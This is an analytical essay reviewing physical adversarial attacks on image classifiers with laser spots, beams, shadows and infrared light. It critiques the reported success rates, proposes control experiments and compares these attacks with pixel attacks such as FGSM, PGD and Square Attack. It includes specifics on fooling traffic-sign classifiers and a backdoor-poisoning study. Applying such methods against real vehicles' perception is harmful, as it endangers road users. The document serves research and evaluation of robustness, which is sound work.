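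Zhao and colleagues then gave their attacked images to captioning models. As scored by a language model, OpenFlamingo's captions got about 28% worse, BLIP-2's about 21% and the larger LLaVA-1.6's about 15%. Attacks with light therefore still work on some transformers, and they transfer to systems that produce sentences. *CAPAA* reports a success rate of 93.75% against a plain vision transformer, though with a projector and a single target object, a teddy. However, LLaVA-1.6 dates from January 2024, and these results are weak evidence about the commercial models of late 2026.

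### Hair slides, envelopes and tennis balls

When laser spots fool ResNet50, some wrong labels recur. In the main test by Hu and colleagues, hair slide and joystick were among the most common. The list also includes peacock, remote control, tennis ball and spotted salamander, all of which are round or spotted in some way. Elsewhere, the researchers mention bubble, carton, envelope and petri dish.

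Hu and colleagues looked at ImageNet's training photographs for some of these classes. Many of the hair slides had shiny plastic crystals that resembled laser spots, and the researchers report similar features for bubble, carton, envelope and petri dish. They conclude that the spots carry features of these classes.

This is plausible for a petri dish, but less so for an envelope. They also looked for spots only in classes they already knew were wrong answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs in each, so someone determined could find something shiny or round in almost any class. A fairer check would be to have people who don't know the results rate all the classes for spot-like features, and then test whether the highly rated classes appear more often among the errors.

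Duan and colleagues took a more careful approach with their laser beams. They counted how often the network chose each label before and after they drew a beam onto the photographs, and reported the label that gained most in each band of wavelengths:

| Wavelength | Biggest gain as first choice | Biggest gain among the five best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 380–470 nm | Feather boa, 0.10% to 2.20% | Feather boa, 0.32% to 8.76% |
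| 470–560 nm | Tennis ball, 0.10% to 2.46% | Spotlight, 0.64% to 7.98% |
| 560–650 nm | Rapeseed, 0.13% to 1.94% | Candle, 0.19% to 6.21% |
| 650–740 nm | Volcano, 0.11% to 2.14% | Goldfish, 0.26% to 6.63% |

A label that applies to one photograph in a thousand should account for about 0.1% of predictions, and most of these labels started near that level. The gains fit the colours well, since tennis balls are yellow-green, fields of rapeseed are yellow, and erupting volcanoes are red. But the effect is small. More than 97% of the top predictions in the tennis-ball band were still other labels. These are also the largest gains among 1,000 labels, so the typical label gained much less.

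Duan and colleagues divide the errors into two kinds. In the first, the light combines with the object to produce the wrong label. The network classified a hedgehog with a violet-blue beam across its spines as a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, and a king snake with a yellow beam as corn. In the second, the beam alone seems to produce the wrong label, as when the network classified an image as a swab.

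They also made attention maps with class activation mapping. ResNet50 ends by averaging its features over a coarse grid of positions, so its raw score for a label is, apart from a constant, an average of contributions from different parts of the picture. The map shows which parts contributed most. In Duan and colleagues' examples, a beam in the corner of the picture was enough to shift the network's prediction towards "bubble" or "volcano".

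Such a map shows where the support for "volcano" came from, but not whether support for the original object also fell. The examples are also few and chosen by hand. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) describe a more general problem in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*: some methods of this type produce convincing pictures even for networks with random weights.

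### Added evidence, hidden objects or unfamiliar images?

These errors have at least three possible explanations. The spots may add evidence for another class, hide parts of the object, or make the picture so unlike the training photographs that the network's answer becomes unreliable.

Confidence scores are a poor way to tell whether laser spots hide the object or add evidence for another label. For example, ResNet50 might give a clean photograph a raw score of 12 for "quail" and 9 for "peacock". If spots hide the quail, its score might drop to 8.8. If they add evidence for a peacock, that score might rise to 12.2. "Peacock" wins by 0.2 in both cases, so softmax makes its confidence score $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times that of "quail". Researchers could tell the two cases apart by comparing each raw score with the average for all 1,000 labels. They would need the average because adding the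 same amount to every raw score doesn't change the classifier's answer. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues report raw scores.

Recent research on spurious features makes added evidence a more believable explanation. A spurious feature is something that often appears with an object but isn't part of it, such as a bird feeder in photographs of birds. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models, which take both images and text, whether they could see objects that weren't in a picture. GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes for 0.2% of ImageNet photographs without a misleading cue and 5.2% of those with one. For Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, the rate rose from 1.9% to 18.8%. They picked the most misleading cue for each class, so these are close to worst cases, and a whole bird feeder is a much richer cue than a coloured dot.

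Kang and colleagues show that small areas can matter just as much. They took a vision transformer that cuts each photograph into 196 patches, removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the confidence in the right label fell. Then they divided the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most important patch lay outside the box. The average ratio for correctly classified photographs was 0.64, but it reached 4.99 for "space bar" and 3.35 for "ping-pong ball". In some pictures, the network relied on a photographer's watermark, so a few bright dots might also support a label.

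Their rapeseed example also calls for some caution as evidence of a link between the two sets of results. Rapeseed, the label that gained most from yellow beams, was among the ten classes with the highest ratios for all three transformers they tested. But Kang and colleagues found that the boxes for rapeseed sometimes mark a few plants and sometimes the whole field, so a patch outside the box may still show rapeseed.

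Small spots are less likely to fool classifiers by hiding the object. If the program adds light to the image, a full-strength green spot erases detail only in the green channel. A thin line hides even less, yet Wang and colleagues fooled ResNet50 on 76.9% of photographs by drawing a single coloured line, almost the same rate as AdvLS with random colours. If the spots were large, however, they could cover much of the object, and hiding it would be a serious possibility.

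The evidence for unfamiliarity comes mainly from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022). They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet50 on the results. Its predictions soon changed, even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the object. Predictions clustered on a few labels, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

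Carton is also one of the labels that Hu and colleagues attribute to spot-like features in the training photographs. Black squares and coloured discs have little in common, so "carton" may be a label that ResNet50 tends to give damaged images. If so, the resemblance that Hu and colleagues saw between the laser spots and features of cartons was a coincidence.

A pattern can be both unfamiliar and evidence for another class, though. Jain and colleagues point out that "crossword puzzle" is a fairly reasonable answer for a picture full of black squares. Such squares are unfamiliar on a flatworm but common in the training photographs of crosswords. Laser spots may work the same way, by forming an accidental pattern that the network treats as the subject of the picture.

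The dependence on colour is the best evidence so far that the light adds features of another class. Such features explain the tennis ball and volcano labels, but these are a small share of the errors. Many of the others may be near misses, such as quail and peacock, where any slight disturbance could change the label. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, to measure how closely each wrong label was related to the original one. Doing the same for AdvLS would show how many of its successes were near misses.

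### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A direct test would keep the spots of each successful attack in place and change one thing at a time. Nobody appears to have done this for AdvLS. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change | Spots add evidence | Spots hide the object | Image is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each spot with a blurred copy of what lies under it | Right label returns | Wrong label often remains | Right label usually returns |
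| Keep only the spots on the background | Wrong label often remains | Right label returns | Wrong label often remains |
| Change the colour of all the spots | Wrong label changes with the colour | Colour matters little | The same few labels appear for every colour |
| Draw the spots on a plain grey picture | The same wrong label appears | No link to the wrong label | A fallback such as "carton" appears |

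It would be most useful to test the blurred copies first, because blurring removes detail without adding coloured light. If ResNet50 still got most of these pictures wrong, hiding the object would explain most of the attack. Changing the colour would help to separate the other two explanations, and would show whether hair slides and joysticks appear with every colour or only with those that resemble the training photographs.

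Vision transformers allow a cleaner version of the first test, because researchers can remove a patch without putting anything in its place. When a set of spots fools a transformer, they can remove every patch that a spot touches. If the model then gives the right label, the light itself caused the mistake. If it still gives a wrong label, losing those parts of the picture was enough to cause one. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer often gave the same label after they removed large parts of an image this way, so the test is likely to count against hiding as the explanation. The result might not carry over to ResNet50, which can't leave out part of an image.

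Retraining the network on photographs with random laser spots is another possible test, but its result would be harder to interpret. It would probably make the network more resistant, as when Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out at random and it changed its answers much less often. But a success would fit both explanations equally well, because retraining would both make the spots familiar and teach the network that they are no evidence for a hair slide.

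## Does the attack work with real lasers and cameras?

In the physical tests by Hu and colleagues, green laser spots fooled ResNet50 in all 25 indoor photographs and in 72 of 108 outdoor ones. Real lasers can probably fool the network, but it is hard to tell how often, because the paper doesn't report how ResNet50 labelled the same scenes with the lasers off.

Hu and colleagues used ten green laser pointers, ten tripods and an iPhone 6s. The targets were a street sign and a cleaver, and all the outdoor tests used a stop sign. They write that the choice of camera makes no difference, but give no data for this.

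### How many photographs is 80.56%?

Hu and colleagues report only a percentage for each angle, but the counts are easy to recover. If they divided the 108 outdoor photographs equally among three angles, each angle had 36, and all three percentages match whole numbers of photographs:

| Angle | Reported success rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80.56% | 29 of 36 | 65–90% |
| 30° | 77.78% | 28 of 36 | 62–88% |
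| 45° | 41.67% | 15 of 36 | 27–58% |

The last column shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with each count. It uses the Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ photographs is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 29 of 36, this gives 77.6%, plus or minus 12.6 points.

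The results give no real support to Hu and colleagues' conclusion that AdvLS is "significantly more robust" than AdvLB in the physical world. They compare AdvLS's 80.56% success rate at 0° with the 77.43% that Duan and colleagues reported for AdvLB outdoors. But 77.43% is well inside the interval for the AdvLS rate, and with 36 photographs the difference comes to about one photograph. The comparison also uses only the best of the three angles. Over all 108 photographs, AdvLS succeeded 66.7% of the time, which is below AdvLB's figure.

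These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the photographs are independent. The attack tends to have the same result on pictures of one stop sign taken from nearly the same position, especially if they share an arrangement of spots. The paper doesn't report how many arrangements the researchers tried.

The indoor result has the same weakness. The attack succeeded in all 25 photographs, but that is consistent with a true success rate as low as 87%, and the photographs show only a few objects.

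Hu and colleagues tested physical transfer on the same seven networks as in the simulated test, and these results are also clearer as counts. The reported percentages fit totals of 29, 28 and 15, which confirms the counts above. For example, the 10.34% for Inception v3 at 0° is 3 of 29.

| Network | 0° (of 29) | 30° (of 28) | 45° (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| VGG19 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
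| MobileNet | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| GoogLeNet | 28 | 28 | 13 |
| ResNet101 | 29 | 28 | 13 |
| DenseNet | 29 | 28 | 15 |
| AlexNet | 29 | 28 | 15 |

In simulation, green spots transferred to VGG19 83.2% of the time and to DenseNet 54.5% of the time. With real light, the order reversed. VGG19 misread only 27 of the 72 photographs, and DenseNet misread all of them. DenseNet may simply have trouble with that stop sign, since the real-light test used one sign in one place, while the simulated test used hundreds of different photographs.

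### Would ResNet50 fail with the lasers off?

Since AdvLS is untargeted, any misclassification counts as a success, including errors that would have happened without the laser. Outdoors, glare, an unusual angle or a busy background could cause such errors. Duan and colleagues raise this problem and put their indoor objects in front of a black background to reduce it.

A proper control needs three sets of photographs from the same positions: one without lasers, one with spots in random places, and one with the spots where the search put them. If the network's error rates on these sets are $e_0$, $e_r$ and $e_s$, the total effect of the attack splits into two parts:

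$$e_s - e_0 = (e_r - e_0) + (e_s - e_r)$$

The first bracket is the effect of shining any ten spots on the object, and the second is the additional effect of the search. Hu and colleagues report only $e_s$. They presumably began each search with a photograph that ResNet50 classified correctly, but getting one photograph right doesn't guarantee that the network would get 36 similar ones right.

Some details suggest that the lasers didn't cause all of the errors. In one simulated test, 15 spots fooled ResNet50 on about half the photographs. Outdoors, ten spots fooled it in 29 of 36 photographs from the front, although real light is much harder to control. Larger spots or a better search might explain the difference, but ResNet50 may also often misclassify the sign without any lasers. The main wrong labels outdoors were "park bench" and "lawn mower", which a lawn behind the sign could explain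 at least as well as green dots could.

The transfer results for Inception v3 raise the same doubt. Only 3 photographs at 0° fooled both networks, compared with 18 at 30°, while ResNet50's own total hardly changed. Either the spots were more effective against Inception v3 at 30°, or the network misclassified the sign from that angle even without them. Photographs taken from the same angles without the laser would show which.

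On the other hand, a sign should be harder to recognise from the side, yet ResNet50 made 14 fewer errors at 45° than at 0°. This is hard to explain if the angle caused most of the errors. Indoors, the main wrong labels included "modem" and "croquet ball", and modems often have small green lights. Without the control, I can only guess at the cause, but these results are compatible with the lasers causing many of the errors.

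Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, ran this control for a different light-based attack. They placed spinning blades with infrared LEDs in front of traffic signs. To a camera without an infrared filter, the blades look like a bright disc, which was 30 cm across in the main tests. With the LEDs on, a ResNet-50 trained on German traffic signs misread a stop sign in at least 99.7% of the video frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. With the LEDs off and the blades still spinning, it classified every frame correctly, so the light must have caused the errors.

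They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the kind of model Hu and colleagues attacked. Unlike the other models in that comparison, it made a notable number of errors at 15 and 20 metres even with the LEDs off, so its 100% error rate at those distances with the LEDs on is weak evidence for the attack. Its 100% error rate at 10 metres is much better evidence, because it made few errors there on the unlit sign. Hu and colleagues don't report how far their camera was from the stop sign.

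Kühr and colleagues also moved the disc over part of the letter "S", where their simulation had rated it as ineffective. There, the full disc fooled the traffic-sign ResNet-50 in 1.45% of frames at 5 metres, 5.26% at 10 metres, 85.8% at 15 metres and 100% at 20 metres. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the light's position at close range, but not at all at 20 metres. This comparison is harsher than random placement because they chose a bad position on purpose.

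For laser spots, researchers could run part of the control on existing photographs. In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) published 676 photographs of Chinese traffic signs with real laser spots on them and 158 of signs without spots. They held the laser pointer more than 30 metres from the sign and took the pictures with an iPhone 12 mini from 5 to 30 metres away.

Xu and colleagues needed the photographs for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to connect a laser spot with a chosen label. After they altered 5% of the training images, real spots produced the chosen label, "stop and yield", in 90.5% to 95.3% of the photographs, depending on the colour. A model trained on unaltered images never gave that label. They don't report how often that model gave some other wrong label, which is what a test of AdvLS would need to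 measure.

Anyone could measure the effect of random spots by running an ordinary traffic-sign classifier on both sets of photographs. The result might be an underestimate, because Xu and colleagues kept the lasers off the signs' black text. No published study appears to have done this, or to have repeated the AdvLS tests with visible lasers and a control.

### From a drawn spot to a photographed one

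A program can give every pixel in a spot the same strong green, but a photographed spot also depends on the daylight, the surface and the camera. A simple model for one colour channel is

$$v = \min\big(255,\ k\,t\,\rho\,(A + L)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the recorded value, $A$ is the ambient light falling on the surface, $L$ is the added laser light, and $\rho$ is the share of light the surface reflects towards the camera. The exposure time is $t$, and $k$ is a constant for the lens and sensor. The model leaves out the tone curve phones apply to their pictures.

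Suppose the green channel has a value of 100 in daylight without the laser. If the laser light is as strong as the daylight, the value rises to 200. If it is a tenth as strong, the value rises only to 110. To match the 255 of a full-strength simulated spot, a real laser would have to be at least 1.55 times as strong as the daylight.

Whether a pointer can do this depends mainly on the spot's size. Hu and colleagues don't give the power of their pointers, but Duan and colleagues used 5 milliwatts. A green pointer of that power emits about 3 lumens. Spread over a disc 2 cm across, that light adds roughly 10,000 lux, about as much as daylight in open shade and a tenth of direct sunlight. Over a disc 5 cm across, it adds only about 1,500 lux. If a stop sign 75 cm wide fills the picture, those discs would be about 6 and 15 pixels across. Small spots could therefore show up clearly in the shade,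 but larger ones would be faint in the sun.

Xu and colleagues likewise note that strong natural light makes a laser spot look more transparent. When they tuned simulated green spots to work with their real photographs, an opacity of 60 out of a maximum of 255 worked best. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which describes a printed pattern that coloured light activates, also reports that its attack succeeded more often at 8 pm than at 2 pm.

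Most road signs are retroreflective, so they send light back towards its source. A laser spot on one can therefore look bright to someone beside the laser pointer and much dimmer to a camera a few metres away. Tests on paper signs or indoor objects may not show this effect.

The viewing angle also changes the shape of the pattern. When a flat sign is viewed from an angle $\phi$ to the side, horizontal distances on it appear multiplied by $\cos\phi$. The sign and its spots look 13% narrower at 30° and 29% narrower at 45°. This could explain why AdvLS did almost as well at 30° as from the front but much worse at 45°, if the researchers reused the arrangement of spots they had found for the front view. Projector attacks have had the same difficulty, and *CAPAA* describes an earlier one as limited to a fixed camera position.

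Besides adjusting the exposure, a phone camera corrects the white balance, which can shift all the colours. Kühr and colleagues found that reflections and white balance made their real stop sign a different red from the simulated one. The attack still worked, but the most common wrong labels changed. Even with a fixed exposure time, image brightness may not be proportional to the room light. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a study of printed patches, the room light ranged from 4 to 61 lux, a factor of about 15. The corresponding range in the images was 68 to 243 lux, a factor of less than 4.

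The centre of a very bright spot also turns white, because all three colour channels reach their maximum, and only the rim shows the laser's colour. Xu and colleagues therefore tested simulated spots with a highlighted centre, which improved their results for red and green. In a few of their photographs, an overexposed blue spot looked so much like a slanted arrow that the model labelled the sign "motor vehicle lane". A laser aimed straight into the lens causes much more saturation. In *SoK* (2024), a study of camera security, such a laser hid a stop sign from an object detector until the researchers switched on high dynamic range, a mode that copes better with very bright areas.

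Aiming ten pointers is another source of error. If each spot has a 90% chance of landing close enough to its planned position, all ten do so only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time. An arrangement can probably tolerate a few misplaced spots, but the AdvLS search doesn't test this.

Hu and colleagues write that their physical pictures have "an excellent consistency" with the simulated ones. They support this with a few pairs of images but don't measure the difference in colour or position. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) dealt with the difference between simulated and physical images more carefully in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, where the attack uses shadows. They first cast a trial shadow on a traffic sign and measured how much it darkened the surface. Their search then tested each candidate shadow on the original photograph and on ten copies with random changes in perspective, brightness,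 blur and shadow strength. Hu and colleagues could have measured one laser spot in a similar way to find out how realistic the simulated spots in AdvLS were.

### Was AdvLS the first daytime attack with light?

Hu and colleagues call AdvLS the first light-based physical attack that works in the daytime. This claim depends on whether a shadow counts as light. In March 2022, three months before AdvLS, Zhong and colleagues published a shadow attack that they also described as "light-based". They used a piece of cardboard to cast a triangular shadow on an American 25 mph speed limit sign in sunlight, then filmed the sign while moving the camera towards it. Their classifier misclassified all 220 frames, 211 of them as "speed limit 35".

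This is only one video of one sign, and Zhong and colleagues don't report a version without the shadow. But it is at least as good a daytime demonstration as the one for AdvLS. Hu and colleagues discuss it in their introduction.

They could make the narrower claim that AdvLS was the first attack to work by adding light to an object in the daytime. That may be correct, but "daytime" can mean anything from about 1,000 lux under heavy cloud to 100,000 lux in direct sun, and they report neither the weather nor the light level. On the estimate above, a small spot from a 5-milliwatt pointer would be ten times as strong as the daylight under heavy cloud, but only a tenth as strong as direct sun. Strong sun helps a shadow attack and hurts a laser attack, so success in one kind of daylight is weak evidence of success in the other.

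They also write that earlier light-based attacks would be "completely disabled" in a well-lit daytime scene, but they didn't test AdvLB in daylight.

### Moving cameras

The AdvLS tests used still photographs, but a camera in a car sees the sign from a new distance and angle in every frame. *Embodied Laser Attack*, which appeared in 2023 and came out at a conference in 2024, replaces the fixed pattern with a system that adapts to the scene. The method, ELA for short, uses a single laser beam instead of spots and works in three steps:

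1. A camera at a fixed position watches the approaching car. A small neural network takes the rectangle around the car and estimates where the sign appears in the car's own view, and how distorted it looks.
2. An agent chooses the slope, width and wavelength of the beam.
3. A controllable laser emitter projects the beam onto the sign.

The agent learns by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. It receives a reward for fooling a group of substitute classifiers and a penalty for each extra step. A second reward favours thin beams and visible colours. Most of the learning happens before the attack, so the agent can choose a beam without querying the car's classifier.

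The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 frames of a drive for each of four signs. They compared it with AdvLB and AdvLS against Inception v3, which they had trained to recognise traffic signs:

| Sign | AdvLB | AdvLS | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 7% | 5% | 60% |
| Speed limit 60 | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| Speed limit 90 | 15% | 17% | 76% |
| Stop | 6% | 1% | 40% |

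AdvLS took 0.46 to 2.77 seconds to find its pattern, and ELA took 0.13 to 0.22 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in 2.77 seconds and 3 metres in 0.22 seconds, so the photograph used for the slowest AdvLS search would be badly out of date when the search finished.

However, the comparison favours ELA in two ways. Its agent had practised on Inception v3 as one of the substitute classifiers, and none of the methods had access to the classifier's outputs during the attack, although AdvLB and AdvLS need those outputs to search. The low figures show that a fixed pattern works poorly when the view changes, but they don't measure how well AdvLS would do if it could search again for each frame.

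ELA also fooled three classifiers that the agent hadn't trained on, with success rates from 16% to 73%. A fixed beam optimised over many random changes to the images reached 0% to 46%. As a control, beams with random settings succeeded on 0% to 13% of frames, depending on the sign, while the agent's beams succeeded on 39% to 65%. The classifiers had made no errors on the clean test frames, so most of the effect came from the agent's choice of settings. In Hu and Shi's simulated tests with coloured light, by contrast, random placement accounted for most of the success.

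The paper also reports a "physical" test that apparently involved no laser. One person held a stop sign while another walked past with a camera. The researchers then ran the attack on the recorded video, which this report counts as a simulated test. The success rate was 44% to 52% in four daytime or mixed conditions and 68% at night.

Other kinds of light have fooled classifiers on images taken from a moving vehicle. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) reports a success rate of at least 80.5% outdoors with infrared lasers, which affect only cameras that let infrared light through. Kühr and colleagues attached a 15 cm version of their LED display to a speed limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it five times, at no more than 10 km/h. Depending on the run, their traffic-sign ResNet-50 misread 28% to 64% of the frames, and a vision transformer misread 73% to 95%.

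## How do laser spots compare with pixel perturbations?

An attacker who can edit the image file has little reason to use laser spots. Ordinary pixel attacks fool ResNet50 on almost every ImageNet photograph, sometimes with fewer queries and much fainter changes. Spots are useful when the attacker can't edit the file and has to change the scene in front of the camera. An attacker can put ten dots on a road sign with ten laser pointers, but can't adjust 150,528 colour values on it one by one.

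### Three ways to measure a change

Let $r = x_{adv} - x$ be the difference between the attacked image and the clean one, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Papers on pixel attacks usually measure it with the $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance described earlier, or with $L_0$, which counts the changed values:

$$\lVert r \rVert_0 = \text{number of } r_i \neq 0, \qquad \lVert r \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}, \qquad \lVert r \rVert_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$$

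A limit on $L_0$ allows a few changes of any size. (Researchers often count changed pixels rather than changed values, as in the figures below.) A limit on $L_\infty$ lets the attacker change every value in the image, but none by much. A limit on $L_2$ lets the attacker choose between a few large changes and many small ones.

### Attacks that use gradients

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, changes the whole image in one step:

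$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's score for the correct label falls. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each colour value would increase or reduce the loss, and FGSM moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it.

If the network were linear, this would be the best possible attack under an $L_\infty$ limit. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at input value $i$, a small change $r$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i r_i$, and the largest rise the limit allows is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With $\epsilon = 4/255$ and an average $|g_i|$ of 0.001 (an invented figure) over the image's 150,528 values, the loss rises by about $0.0157 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 2.4$. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's score, that score falls from 0.90 to about 0.085.

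In the best-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than the smallest change that works.

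Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

After each step, $\Pi$ clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the clean image or left the range from 0 to 1. PGD starts from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the clean image and computes a new gradient at every step. Recomputing the gradient helps because real networks are only roughly linear.

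Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, ran ten steps of PGD with $\epsilon = 2/255$, which changes each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. This fooled ResNet50 on 92.87% of their ImageNet images, a higher rate than AdvLS reached with any colour. But the same images rarely fooled other classifiers, succeeding 6.39% of the time on DenseNet121, 4.77% on VGG19 and 6.81% on MobileNet-v2. The corresponding figures for randomly coloured spots, after the rough correction for mistakes on clean photographs, were 52%, 74% and 89%.

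Part of that gap comes from the size of the change. When Huang and colleagues doubled the limit on pixel changes to 4/255 and used an attack with momentum, which keeps some of the direction of earlier steps, transfer rose to 30–35%. Still, spots appear to transfer better than faint noise, so an attacker who can't query the target might prefer them.

### Square Attack needs only the scores

Comparing AdvLS with PGD is unfair because PGD has access to the model's weights. *Square Attack* is a better comparison because it uses only confidence scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against a normally trained ResNet-50, almost the same setting that Hu and colleagues used.

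The $L_\infty$ version starts by covering the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, which raise or lower each colour channel by $\epsilon$. It then repeatedly picks a random square, gives the whole square a new random combination of raised and lowered channels, and keeps the result if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label has shrunk. The squares start about 50 pixels wide and get smaller during the search. The search modifies a single image, without a population or crossover.

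Pixel perturbations with $\epsilon = 0.05$, or about 13 steps out of 255, had a failure rate of 0.0% against ResNet-50. They took an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. AdvLS took an average of 143.0 queries with green spots, its best colour, and failed on 12.3% of the photographs.

The $L_2$ version succeeded on 99.3% of the photographs with a limit of 5, but needed 616 queries on average. This average includes difficult photographs on which rival attacks failed. It fell to 287 when Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the photographs on which all three attacks they compared succeeded. They also plotted the success rate over the first 200 queries, the kind of comparison that is missing for AdvLS and AdvLB.

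Another of their experiments suggests why round spots might be a reasonable shape for an attack. They changed the same number of pixels per step, either scattered at random or packed into a square. With an independent random sign for every pixel, the attack took 401 queries on average with scattered changes and 153 with squares. A compact patch completely covers more of the positions where a convolutional network applies its filters than scattered pixels do. A disc is compact too, although they didn't test discs.

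### The one-pixel attack

The pixel attack most similar to AdvLS changes a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) describe each change with five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, and the red, green and blue values. The same five numbers define a laser spot, and Su and colleagues also search for them with an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the model's scores.

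Their algorithm, differential evolution, keeps 400 candidates and makes 400 new ones per generation, each by combining three existing candidates chosen at random. Each new candidate competes with just one older candidate, its "parent", and replaces the parent only if it does more damage. This keeps the population more varied than the selection rule in AdvLS does.

The attack is known for success rates of around 70%, such as the 70.97% quoted in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), but the tests used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. In their published results, Su and colleagues fooled three networks on 63.53% to 72.85% of a noisy version of these images, counting some that the networks had already misclassified. On the original images, counting only those first classified correctly, the rates were 22.60% to 35.20%.

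On ImageNet, one-pixel attacks fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of photographs, using an average of 25,600 queries per photograph, more than 100 times as many as AdvLS needed for ResNet50. AdvLS is in effect a one-pixel attack with ten or more much larger pixels, and the extra area evidently makes a big difference.

Su and colleagues also compared their attack with random search on the small images, a comparison missing for AdvLS. Differential evolution fooled VGG16 on 63.53% of the noisy images, and random search did so on 15.57%. The rates were closer for another network, AllConv, at 68.71% and 49.70%. Su and colleagues write that both methods had the same number of evaluations, but they also describe the random search as 100 tries per image, far fewer than the evolutionary search used, so some of the latter's advantage may come from more evaluations.

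### Sparse and large, or dense and small?

To put these attacks on one scale, take 15 discs with a radius of 3 pixels. The radius is only an illustration, since the real one is unknown. Each disc contains 29 pixels, so without overlaps the group covers 435 of the 50,176 pixels in the image, or 0.87%. If every colour channel there shifts by half its range, the $L_2$ change is

$$\sqrt{435 \times 3 \times 0.5^2} \approx 18.1$$

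If noise instead shifts every value in the image by 8/255, the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 12.2$$

| Change | Pixels changed | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, at the average strength used on AlexNet | 1 | about 1.1 | about 0.62 |
| One disc of radius 3 | 29 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Noise of 4/255 everywhere | 50,176 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| Noise of 8/255 everywhere | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
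| Fifteen discs of radius 3 | 435 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| Noise of 0.05 everywhere | 50,176 | 19.4 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have nearly the same $L_2$ size, and the last is the largest change that Square Attack could make in its $L_\infty$ test. At roughly that size, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 essentially every time. With an $L_2$ limit of 5, not much more than the size of a single disc, it still succeeded on 99.3% of the photographs. So if the real AdvLS spots were about this big, AdvLS used its $L_2$ budget inefficiently.

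The linear approximation behind FGSM helps explain this. With the same invented gradient of 0.001 per value, the 15 discs would raise the loss by at most $435 \times 3 \times 0.5 \times 0.001 \approx 0.65$, compared with 4.7 for the noise of 8/255. The calculation is crude, because half the colour range is far too big a change for a linear approximation and an attacker can put the spots where the network is most sensitive. But it shows how tiny changes to 150,000 values can raise the loss more than large changes to 1,300.

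The table's figure for the discs also depends on the laser's colour. A green laser mainly raises the green channel, and if only that channel shifts by half its range, the $L_2$ change drops from 18.1 to 10.4. Radius has a larger effect. Fifteen discs with a radius of 20 pixels would cover more than a third of the picture and produce an $L_2$ change of about 119 if all three channels shift by half their range.

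### Can people hardly see 15 spots?

The illustration casts doubt on the claim by Hu and colleagues that the naked eye can hardly detect 15 spots. A disc with a radius of 3 is 7 pixels across, or about 3 mm in a photograph shown 10 cm wide. Inside the disc, the colour changes 16 times as much as it would under noise of 8/255. Most people would see such a dot on a plain wall, though they might miss it among wet leaves or on a pale surface, where added light barely shows. Smaller or dimmer spots would fit the claim better, but they would probably also fool the network less often.

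People who write about these attacks use "stealthy" or "covert" for at least three different properties:

- **Invisibility.** A viewer can't tell that anything has changed, even when looking for it.
- **Looking natural.** A viewer may see the change but takes it for something ordinary, such as a reflection.
- **Brief exposure.** The change is there only for a moment, so few people get the chance to see it.

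Faint pixel noise is meant to be invisible. Huang and colleagues instead change the brightness of parts of a photograph, reasoning that the result will look natural because viewers are used to odd lighting. Hu and Shi call a natural look "spatial stealthiness" and brief exposure "temporal stealthiness", and claim that their reflected-light attack has both.

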